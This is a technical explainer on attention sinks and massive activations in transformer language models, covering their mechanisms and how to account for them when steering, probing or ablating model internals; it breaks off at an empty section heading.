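# Attention sinks and the first token: where interventions inside a language model can act

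## What the first token does inside a language model

An attention sink is a position in a language model's input that receives a large share of attention from many later positions, regardless of what the token there means. In most transformer language models, the design behind today's chatbots, the strongest sink is the first position. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, which has no meaning of its own. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, goes to the BOS token. The model's internal representation of that token also contains a few values that are roughly a thousand or more times the median, which researchers call massive activations.

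Anyone who reads or edits a model's internal states, whether by steering, probing, ablation or activation patching, has to choose the positions at which to do it, and the first position behaves unlike the others. Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its states, or rotating them, while the model runs. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property, such as the topic of a text, from the states. Ablation removes a component or a value by setting it to zero or to its average, or by projecting out a direction. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what it causes.

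### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, usually a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a channel. The model has a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both read a normalized copy of the vector and add their output to the original:

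new vector = old vector + block(normalized old vector)

Because blocks only add, a large value that one block writes stays in the stream until some later block writes its negative.

Llama and many related models normalize with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector h with d channels to √d · h / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. It then multiplies each channel by a learned weight, which can be folded into the next weight matrix. Before that multiplication, the rescaled vector always has length √d, so a block's input depends on the direction of the residual stream and hardly at all on its length.

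An attention block contains several heads that run side by side. From each token's normalized vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each available token j and divides by a constant, which gives a score, or logit, s_ij. The softmax formula turns the logits into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

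The head then outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by those weights. A causal mask limits this average to token i and the tokens before it, because the model must predict text it has not yet seen. The token at position 0, the first in the input, can therefore attend only to itself.

### Why weights that sum to one produce a sink

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is relevant.

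An attention head updating the fourth token of an input might have logits of 5, 1, 0 and 0 for positions 0 to 3. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7, 1 and 1.

| Position | Logit | Weight with the sink | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sink) | 5 | 96.9% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7% | 21.2% |

The sink takes 97% of the attention weight and the other three tokens share 3%. Removing the sink leaves those three with 100%, about 32 times as much, although their logits have not changed. Their weights relative to one another also stay the same, but the head's output becomes larger.

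When a head puts 97% of its attention on the sink, the effect on its output depends on the sink's value vector. If that vector is close to zero, the sink adds almost nothing, and the head's output is the small contribution of the remaining 3%. This is called no-op attention, because the head runs but barely changes the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's residual stream has a far larger norm than those of other tokens, while its keys and values have much smaller norms.

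Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so the head does next to nothing when it attends to BOS.

Experimental evidence supports the sum-to-one explanation. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which scores each token independently, so the weights need not sum to one, and no sinks emerged. They claim only that sinks stem at least partly from softmax, and that caution looks right. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports an analogous effect in Mamba, a family of state-space models without softmax attention. The first token's share rises with depth, and by the final layers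 it dominates nearly every other token. Softmax may explain why a sink is useful in a transformer, but it may not be the only reason a first token can come to dominate.

### The life cycle of a massive activation

Massive activations and attention sinks tend to occur at the same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations give rise to sinks in the Llama and Qwen families.

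Massive activations start abruptly. In Llama 2 7B they appear in the feed-forward block of the second layer, and in Qwen3 8B in that of the seventh; before that block, the first token's values are ordinary. The feed-forward blocks in these models compute two linear readings of their input, pass one of them through a smooth gate called SiLU, and multiply the two together, so the output can grow with the square of the input. For the few channels where massive activations occur, the massive channels, Sun and colleagues found that the calculation reduces to roughly

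output in channel k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here h is the normalized input, λ_k is a very large number, and s is a direction that all the massive channels nearly share. Only a token whose vector points along s activates these channels, and it activates all of them together in fixed proportions.

That formula assumes that the SiLU gate passes its input through almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this assumption in six models and found that it roughly holds in one. They offer a simpler explanation, in which the trigger is a single input channel rather than a general direction. In Llama-3.2-1B it is channel 894. When they fed the model five random tokens, that channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four, and no other channel of the first token reached 2. They then gave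 the feed-forward block random noise. Moving the largest noise value into channel 894 produced massive activations, up to about 400 in size, while moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 produced none. The square law still holds, since they prove that the output grows with the square of the trigger channel's value once that value is large enough.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. That map turns the token toward the trigger for massive activations. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, and they rarely did so anywhere else. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that barely appeared in the training data. Periods and newlines can reach the same state later in a text because the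 early heads at those tokens put most of their attention weight on the token itself, which nearly isolates it from the rest of the text.

Once written, the values stay almost unchanged in the residual stream through the middle layers, because the amounts those layers add to the massive channels are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than what is already there.

Normalization then shrinks the small channels almost to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token has 4,096 channels, two of which hold 1,000 and 500 while the rest hold values around 1. Its norm is about 1,120, and RMSNorm rescales it to 64. The two large values become 57 and 29, and the rest shrink to around 0.06. The result is a sparse vector with two large entries and only a faint trace of the information in the small channels. Since the massive channels keep nearly fixed proportions, this vector is almost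 the same for every token that has massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities approaching 1 between such tokens after the early block, although the same tokens had differed before it.

A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key, which occupies only one or two dimensions of the space available to a head. A sink appears only in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys. The first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are short, as Gu and colleagues found, and the logit is high because the angle between key and query is small. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gets this step wrong when it summarizes the link as massive activations showing up in the keys and so producing large dot products with any query.

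Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write values of matching size and opposite sign into the massive channels, which brings the first token's activations back to a normal range. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second-to-last of 32 layers. Massive activations therefore occur in the middle of the network, where people most often read and edit hidden states.

The chain describes models with the usual design, but a sink can exist without it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Adding an extra normalization at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with a sink, which went from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that squashes each element separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share of sink heads to 61%. The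 first token was still the reference point in that model, through some other mechanism.

### Why the first position is isolated

Because of the causal mask, position 0 can attend only to itself in every layer. Feed-forward blocks never mix tokens, so the state at position 0 in each layer depends only on its state in the layer before. The first token therefore determines that position's state in every layer. If the first token is always the same BOS token, these states are the same for every prompt.

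Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, confirmed this on eight prompts that shared a BOS token and differed afterwards. The norms they recorded at position 0 were as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Norm | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.13 | Embedding | 0.14 |
| Layer 0 | 19.92 | Layer 0 | 6.02 |
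| Layer 5 | 593.68 | Layer 5 | 265.00 |
| Layer 11 | 593.29 | Layer 11 | 265.07 |
| Layer 15 | 594.70 | Layer 15 | 265.10 |
| Layer 20 | 594.55 | Layer 20 | 268.78 |
| Layer 27 (last) | 248.03 | Layer 31 (last) | 325.84 |

The first token's norm was exactly the same across prompts in every row. In Llama it plateaus at about 593, around 14 times the norm at later positions in the same layer, so an ordinary token's norm is roughly 42. The Llama column shows the rise, plateau and fall that Sun and colleagues describe. The Mistral column ends above its plateau, but the norm combines all channels, so it can't show what happened to the ones with massive activations.

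The first token's hidden state is much larger than other tokens' states, so the same edit changes it proportionally less. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a vector of length 20 is about half the length of an ordinary token's state but only about 3% of the length of the state at position 0. An edit at position 0 can also affect every later token through attention, while an edit at a later token cannot affect position 0.

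*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two readings of the sink in the literature. In the first, it is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to. In the second, it is a staging area where the model stores information for later use. With a fixed BOS token, the second reading cannot hold for position 0, because that position is isolated and no information about the prompt can reach it.

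In models without a BOS token, such as Qwen, the first token is an ordinary word, so the sink could carry more information. Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to tell apart texts on four topics. At Qwen's strongest sinks the probes scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They then ran 300 prompts that differed only in the first token. In two heads of layer 5, the identity of that token accounted for 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the head's output at a later position. So the sink in Qwen transmits which token came first, at least in that layer. This fits poorly with the near-constant vector that Sun and colleagues describe. The researchers left out the regressions for deeper heads, which were unstable, so the signal may well fade in later layers.

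*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether isolation causes the sink or merely accompanies it. The experiment used ordinary text without a BOS token and forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token must. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that gave the sixteenth token more than 30% of their attention on average rose from 0.1% to 74%, and massive activations appeared there as well. Llama 2, Qwen2 and Pythia reacted in the same way, but in Mistral the share rose only from 4% to 15%. Giving the first token's keys the position code of another slot made little difference.

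Massive activations seem to arise when attention passes on a token's own value vector unchanged, whether or not the token is isolated. In a text made of one repeated token, attention spreads across many positions, but every value vector is the same, so averaging them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position in such a text, then subsided after a different token entered the sequence. The effect was weaker and depended more on the input in Mistral and Pythia.

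Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, suggest how a feed-forward block could detect an unmixed value. Model the value vectors as having length 1 and a typical cosine similarity of α² with one another. If a head averages them with weights p_i, the expected squared length of its output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σ p_i²

At position 0, the token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 and the output keeps the full length of its value vector. At later positions, attention spreads its weights over several value vectors, and the output is shorter because the parts that differ cancel out. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64. This gap is modest but systematic, and the next feed-forward blocks can amplify it.

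The BOS token can also trigger a sink, and models differ in how much they rely on it. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the share of sink heads in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 89%, with all of the loss in the first two layers. In Mistral, the share fell from 87% to 2%. Ruscio and colleagues, however, report that replacing BOS with a random uncommon token suppressed the sink in Llama-3.2-1B. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that 79% of that model's heads still had a sink without BOS, or with Sun and colleagues' vocabulary test in other Llama models. On balance, the evidence suggests that position alone can trigger the sink in Llama, but it would be unwise to assume this for an untested model.

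GPT-2, an older architecture, forms its sink differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to its token embeddings and a learned constant (a bias) to its queries. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) showed in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first-layer feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into massive activations, and that the query bias aligns with the resulting key. Attention to the sink fell to 3% of its usual level when they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, and to 45% when they set the query bias to zero. It barely changed when they erased the first token's own embedding. Each of these components is missing from some other model that still has a sink, so no single circuit explains all sinks.

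### What the sink is for

An explanation of why heads attend to the first position may not explain why that position needs such large values, or vice versa, though the two questions are often conflated.

Barbero and colleagues address the first. Each attention layer averages tokens together, and with enough layers and enough text the averages become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. They call this over-mixing and argue that the sink slows it down. They bound how strongly a change in one token can affect another by summing over all the paths between the two through the layers, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. In the worked example above, the sink makes every other weight 32 times smaller, so a path with two such weights contributes about a thousand times less.

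When one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B was changed from "greatest" to "best", the disturbance spread much further through the model without the BOS token than with it. In the same study, a small model trained with BOS always in first place lost its sink when BOS was removed, but its prediction loss also rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the model no longer worked properly. If Gemma depends on BOS in a similar way, some of the extra disturbance may come from damage to the model rather than from mixing.

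The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The first prediction holds in the Llama 3.1 family, where 46% of heads in the 8B model give BOS more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. But other explanations also fit these numbers. Sun and colleagues found that the share of sink heads generally rises as training goes better, and doubling the training data raised it from 46% to 63% in a model of the same size.

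The two groups' findings on text length conflict. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and saw almost no sinks with contexts of 128 tokens and many with 2,048. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, the sink share was 42% with contexts of up to 256 tokens and 46% with up to 4,096. It fell to 13% when they scored the model only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into the text, and to about 1% when they started at 2,048. They conclude that sinks serve short-range prediction by letting a head ignore distant text. Model size and the amount of training differ between the two sets of runs, and nobody has yet varied them together. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Mistral lost its sink without BOS, yet its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. However, those texts had at most 64 tokens, and over-mixing should matter least in short texts.

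A second account is that the sink serves as a makeshift bias term, a constant that the architecture lacks. Gu and colleagues describe the first token as a key bias that stores surplus attention and contributes nothing to the values. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave a model explicit learned biases in its attention to replace the sink. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the massive activations then did not form.

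The sink may do more than act as a constant bias, since the weight on it rises and falls with the query, as in the apostrophe head. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that sinks almost disappeared in models with a gate on each head that responds to the current text, but persisted when the gates did not respond to it. This suggests that the sink lets a head without such a gate adjust the strength of its output. The finding is also compatible with over-mixing, since a sink would limit mixing by reducing the output of heads.

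Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, take up the second question, why the values are so large, and look for the answer in training. Training adjusts a model by sending error signals, or gradients, backward through it. The gradient that reaches the first token's value vector is a sum over all later tokens, each weighted by its attention to the first:

gradient at the sink's value = Σ_t a_t0 g_t

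where g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If hundreds of tokens attend to the sink, hundreds of gradients pile up there. RMSNorm offers a way out, because it shrinks the gradients passing back through it roughly in proportion to the size of the vector it normalizes. A token with a huge residual stream therefore protects itself from the pile-up. On this view the sink comes first and the massive activations are a response to it, the reverse of the order in which they appear when a finished model runs.

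One test of this account used V-scale, a small change that shrinks already short value vectors and so weakens the gradient flowing back through them. Models trained with it kept their sinks and had clearly smaller massive activations, as predicted. However, V-scale also slightly alters the forward pass, and the models had only 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds some support from the 410-million-parameter Pythia, where gates on the attention output weakened the same gradient and reduced massive activations. The gates also weakened the sink, so this result separates the two phenomena less clearly.

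Shangwen Sun and colleagues go further and call the pairing of sinks and massive activations an artifact of architecture. They could suppress either one by changing the model's design without making it worse at predicting text. This is good evidence that a transformer can do without massive activations if it trains without them. We can infer little from it about a finished model whose later layers have adapted to a fixed vector at position 0, and zeroing the massive activations in such a model severely damages it.

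## Locating the sinks before intervening

The later layers of a trained model depend on the nearly constant vector at its sinks, so an intervention that accidentally edits a sink can cause damage unrelated to its purpose. The simplest safeguard is to skip index 0, but this works only if the model has a single sink and it is at that index. In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, massive activations appear at the first full stop instead. Some other models form new sinks thousands of tokens into a text. Four measurements will find most sinks if the test inputs exactly match the planned experiment in format and length.

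### Norms, massive activations, attention and values

The search starts with measuring the norm of the residual stream at every position after every layer. A position with massive activations usually stands out, as the first token does in Llama-3.2-3B. The measurements have to cover all layers because the large values appear at some layers and disappear at later ones. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 7B, the feed-forward blocks of the fourth and fifth layers add these values, and blocks in the last two of the 28 layers cancel them.

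A large norm can also come from many moderately large channels, so the next step is to look at single values. Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in the same layer's output. They give these sizes for three models:

| Model | Five largest values | Median |
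|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 |

The criterion leaves borderline cases unclear. In Llama 2 7B, the fifth-largest value is above 100 and nearly 800 times the median, but the researchers count only four massive activations, from two channels at two tokens. A clear gap in the ranking, like the drop from 781 to 51 in Llama 2 13B, is better evidence of massive activations than the exact cut-off.

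Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which are channels with fairly large values at many tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, but none was a channel with massive activations. Averaging each channel over all tokens makes the two hard to tell apart, since a value of 2,622 at one token out of 4,096 adds only 0.64 to the average. The search therefore has to use each channel's maximum over tokens.

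The third measurement is the sink score, the average attention that a position receives from itself and all later tokens. For a head reading T tokens, numbered from 0, the score of position k is

score_k = Σ_{t≥k} a_tk / (T − k)

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink at position k if this score exceeds 0.3, and they report the share of the model's heads that meet this threshold. They concede that there is no principled way to choose it. They picked 0.3 because it was strict without making the result too sensitive to the length of the text, which they fixed at 64 tokens.

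Prompt length affects the first token's score because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over every token available to it, the first token's score is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T. This is 0.07 for 64 tokens, 0.21 for 16 and 0.34 for eight, so in an eight-token prompt a head with uniform attention would be classed as a sink head. Kiya and colleagues warn about the same bias in short sequences. Scores from before and after an edit are comparable only when the prompts are the same length.

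*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes another rule from earlier work, which flags a token if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. If the totals are sums of softmax weights, the average is exactly 1 per head and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text, so a factor of 1,000 can never flag anything in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens.

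Keeping the scores separate by layer also helps. Without BOS, 79% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B have a sink at position 0, but Peng and colleagues found that the share is 91% excluding the first two layers. An edit in the middle of that model acts on nearly the same sink with or without BOS, while an edit in the first two layers does not.

A token that receives high attention isn't necessarily a sink, as the survey points out, because a head may attend to it for its content. The last measurement therefore compares the norm of the candidate's value vector with the norms of ordinary tokens' value vectors in the same head. A much smaller norm suggests no-op attention. This check matters most for punctuation marks, which, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), can attract a lot of attention and still gather information from the words before them. Skipping such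 a mark might remove part of the signal that a steering vector or probe is meant to use.

### Where different models put their sinks

Mingjie Sun and colleagues sorted models into three classes by the tokens at which massive activations occur:

| Location of massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| Starting token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| Starting token and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
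| Starting token, delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The three sizes of Llama 2 fall into three different classes, so a map of one size does not carry over to the others. In the 70B model, even the token "2" can have massive activations, though only in certain contexts, such as dates. Instruction tuning mostly does not change the locations. The one exception in these tests was Mixtral, which lost the massive activations at its newline token.

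Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) ran their main tests in *House of Cards* without a BOS token, which matters a great deal for Mistral. They fed Mistral-7B a short example text and varied the position of BOS. Without BOS, the massive activations were on the first full stop, and the first word had none. With BOS in front, they moved from the full stop to BOS. When BOS came after the full stop, both had them, as expected under the causal mask, which prevents a later token from changing an earlier one.

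This contradicts the table above, which lists the starting token among Mistral's sites. Oh and colleagues note the disagreement, and larger samples support them. In 100 texts, Kiya and colleagues found a sink at the first position in 98% of the heads of Mistral-7B-v0.3 with BOS and in only 3% without it. The first full stop falls at a different index in each text, so averaging scores by index could make it look as if the model has no sink. The search therefore has to identify the sink tokens in each text before averaging their scores.

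Llama and Qwen models behave very differently. In the vocabulary test by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, few tokens failed to develop massive activations at position 0:

| Model | Exceptions | Share with massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 113 of 32,000 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 111 of 32,000 | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 300 of 128,256 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,477 of 152,064 | 98.40% |
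| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,419 of 152,064 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 106 of 151,936 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 112 of 151,936 | 99.93% |

The exceptions are mainly rare characters whose embeddings are still close to their values before training, so they give the early layers little usable information. For an ordinary prompt to one of these seven models, you can safely assume a sink at position 0, but there may be others. Llama 2 7B passes the test at 99.65% and still has a second sink at the first full stop or newline.

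Oh and colleagues repeated their BOS experiment in other families. Every model they tried had massive activations at BOS when it stood first, but the families differed in the other arrangements:

| Model | First word, without BOS | BOS in mid-text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Phi-3 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Mixtral | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | No |

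These entries are based on very few example texts, and the one for Llama 2 is doubtful. When Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the sixteenth token, 76% of the heads in Llama 2 7B had a sink at BOS's new position. In the other experiment, BOS came after a full stop that already had massive activations, which may explain the difference.

Sinks can also appear late in a text and in later layers. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, studied long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-14B and found tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 that looked ordinary up to layer 22 and then turned into sinks. Secondary sinks like these last two to 22 layers and attract less attention than BOS does. They occurred in six of the 11 model families in the study, all six from the Qwen line. Searching only short prompts, or only an early layer, would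 miss them.

To find secondary sinks, Wong and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and the BOS state at the same layer, and flag tokens that score above 0.95. This works because massive activations pull the hidden states of different tokens toward nearly the same direction. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) adds causal evidence from a Llama-based speech recognizer. Rotating the hidden states of two sink tokens away from the BOS direction removed their sinks and massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's state toward it created both.

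In newer designs, the token with the largest activation may not be the one that receives the most attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer in hybrid models, so the study also uses attention to choose its reference tokens. A built-in sink parameter doesn't always keep attention off the first token, which can still draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4.

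### How formatting moves the sink

A missing BOS token is the most common reason for a sink to differ from the one in the published measurements. The omission may be hard to notice from the model's output. In tests by Peng and colleagues, removing BOS raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B only from 2.66 to 2.79. Mistral's predictions improved slightly, even though its sink almost disappeared from position 0.

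A doubled BOS is even harder to notice. A chat template can write the marker into the prompt before the tokenizer adds another. The second copy raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.02 and that of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.05. Gu and colleagues prove that identical tokens at the start of a text have identical hidden states in models with rotary position embeddings, which include Llama and Mistral. Both copies therefore have massive activations, and a script that skips only index 0 will edit the second copy at index 1. Printing the first few token IDs of a prompt will reveal either mistake.

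Chat templates can add sinks. Wong and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-14B, the two template tokens after BOS became sinks at the same layer as BOS and lasted just as long. Editing every token after BOS in that model would therefore alter two sinks in every prompt.

Left padding moves the first real token away from index 0. To process prompts of different lengths together, software often adds padding tokens to the front of the shorter ones and hides them from the real tokens. The first real token can then attend only to itself. When Kiya and colleagues imposed the same limit on a token in mid-text, it became a sink in most heads of the Llama models, so the first real token of a padded prompt very probably does too. Index 0 holds padding in these prompts, so skipping it does not protect the first real token. The search should also exclude padding from its medians and averages.

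A packed sequence, in which several documents share one input, can have more than one sink. If a mask hides each document from the next, every document has an isolated first token and probably its own sink. Without the mask, a BOS token between documents can still form a sink. In an experiment that moved BOS to the sixteenth position, Llama-3.2-3B had a sink at the first position in 89% of heads and at BOS in 43%. For Mistral, the figures were 17% and 64%.

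### Comparing three versions of an intervention

Once the sinks in each input are known, comparing three runs shows whether they matter to an intervention. For steering, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) represents the edit at position t as m_t α v, where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and m_t is 1 or 0. The first run follows the usual practice of setting m_t to 1 at every position. The second sets m_t to 0 at the sinks and 1 elsewhere, and the third sets it to 1 only at the sinks. The same comparison works for ablation and other edits.

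Each run needs measurements of the edit's intended effect, the sink score, and perplexity on unrelated text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise signals general damage. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a similar plan for steering vectors that act on queries. It tracks how much attention leaves the smallest set of tokens that covers 80% of a head's attention, along with accuracy on unrelated tasks. In a sink head, that set would normally include the sink, so a separate sink score is needed to distinguish attention lost by the sink from attention lost by meaningful words.

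| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Skipping the sinks changes nothing, and editing only the sinks does little | The sinks hardly matter to this edit |
| Perplexity rises in the full run and the sinks-only run, but not when the edit skips the sinks | The damage comes through the sinks |
| The intended effect survives in the sinks-only run | Later tokens pick up the edit by attending to the sinks |
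| The sink score changes even when the edit skips the sinks | The edit has changed the queries or keys of ordinary tokens |

A fourth run that skips an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary tokens is an easy control to add. It is especially useful in short prompts, where skipping two positions noticeably weakens the edit. Position 0 also provides an exact check on the code. It cannot receive information from later tokens, so its states must be identical to those of the unedited model whenever the edit skips it. Any difference means the mask is wrong. Sinks later in the text don't offer this check, because edits to earlier tokens can change their states.

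The sinks-only run is the hardest to interpret because the same vector has different effects at different positions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, with attention weights held fixed, adding a vector at one position changes a later token's attention output in proportion to the attention on that position. If a sink receives 80% of a head's attention, an edit there should have 80% of the effect of the same edit at every position. However, this calculation assumes the vector is added after normalization, to the input from which the head computes its values, whereas steering usually adds it to the residual stream before normalization. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sink's state has about 14 times the norm of an ordinary token's, so normalization shrinks the edit there about 14 times as much. This reduces the sink's contribution from 80% to about 6%, less than the 20% from the ordinary tokens.

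A sinks-only run at the usual strength could therefore show no effect only because the edit was too small. Repeating the run with the vector scaled up by the ratio of the two norms tests whether the position itself is unresponsive.

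## Collecting activations for probes and sparse autoencoders

Saving a model's activations does not change its output, so a sink cannot cause the kind of damage it can in steering, but it can still spoil the data. A script that stores the residual stream at every token also stores the sinks, whose states have norms many times larger than those of other tokens. The state of a fixed BOS token contains no information about the prompt, and its large norm distorts averages over tokens and the scores of sparse autoencoders.

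### What a probe can read at the first position

With a fixed BOS token, the state at position 0 of a given layer is the same for every prompt, so a probe on that state always gives the same output. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, at any layer and for any type of probe. If 70% of the prompts in a data set are harmless, the probe can reach 70% accuracy by labeling every prompt harmless, which might be mistaken for modest success. A measure that ignores class sizes reveals the failure, because the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, counting ties as half, is exactly 50%.

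The same argument applies to every token in a shared prefix. If all prompts open with the same system message and chat-template markers, the causal mask makes the model's states identical across prompts at every position before the first token that differs.

A probe score clearly above chance at a fixed BOS token points to noise or a mistake. Ruscio and colleagues tested probes on four topics, so guessing would score 25%, but they report 31% at the BOS position in Llama-3.2-1B and 34% in Mistral. The test used only 64 texts, so one standard error is about five percentage points. Padding or a missing BOS token could also produce such a score by putting an ordinary word first. The study's highest probe accuracy was about 40%, in Mistral, at tokens with sink scores below 0.01.

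When an ordinary token w stands first, the state at position 0 depends on w and on nothing else. The best possible accuracy for a label y is then

Σ_w P(w) · max_y P(y | w)

If half of the prompts in a data set start with "How" and half with "Write", and 80% of the first group are harmless while 80% of the second are harmful, a probe at position 0 can score 80% without access to the rest of the prompt. It would appear to detect harmful requests but would fail when people phrased them differently. A simple control is a classifier given only the first token. A probe at position 0 can't do better than the best such classifier.

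Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, normalization largely erases even the first token's identity from the normalized copy that the model's blocks read. The raw residual stream still holds the channels with small values, so a probe that rescales each channel separately may recover an identity that later blocks can barely detect. Success with such a probe would be weak evidence that the model uses the information.

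### How one position distorts an average

Many pipelines average over tokens, for instance to find the typical norm of a layer. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the norm is about 593 at the first position and 42 elsewhere. The mean norm of a ten-token prompt is then

(593 + 9 × 42) / 10 ≈ 97

which is 2.3 times the norm of an ordinary token. A steering vector scaled to 10% of that mean would have 23% of the length of an ordinary state. The distortion fades in longer prompts, but much more slowly for statistics built on squared lengths, such as variance and squared error:

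| Tokens in the prompt | Mean norm | Mean relative to an ordinary token | First position's share of total squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.1 | 2.31 | 96% |
| 100 | 47.5 | 1.13 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 42.6 | 1.01 | 17% |

At 100 tokens, the mean norm looks nearly normal even though the first position still accounts for two thirds of the total squared norm. The median norm is 42 in all three prompts, so it is the safer summary when a script cannot identify the sinks.

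Mean vectors suffer too. Take two ten-token prompts that share a BOS token and whose other states all point in unrelated directions. In each mean vector, BOS contributes a component of length 59.3 and the other nine tokens together contribute about 12.6. The cosine similarity between the two means is

59.3² / (59.3² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.96

although the texts have nothing in common. Without BOS it would be near zero. Anyone who uses mean-pooled states to compare documents in such a model would find that all short texts look alike.

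A common way to build a probe or steering vector is to subtract one class's mean activation from another's. This removes the BOS contribution only if the prompts have the same length. If one class has 10-token prompts and the other has 20-token prompts, the difference keeps 1/20 of the BOS state, a component of norm 30, so the resulting direction partly measures prompt length.

Dividing each channel by its standard deviation before training doesn't solve the problem if the sinks are still in the data. In Llama 2 7B, one channel can reach 2,622 at the first token. If its values are around 1 at the other nine tokens of a ten-token prompt, its standard deviation is about 786, and rescaling shrinks an ordinary difference of 1 to about 0.001. A probe with a penalty on large weights would then make almost no use of the channel, even if it held useful information at ordinary tokens.

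### Principal components and compression valleys

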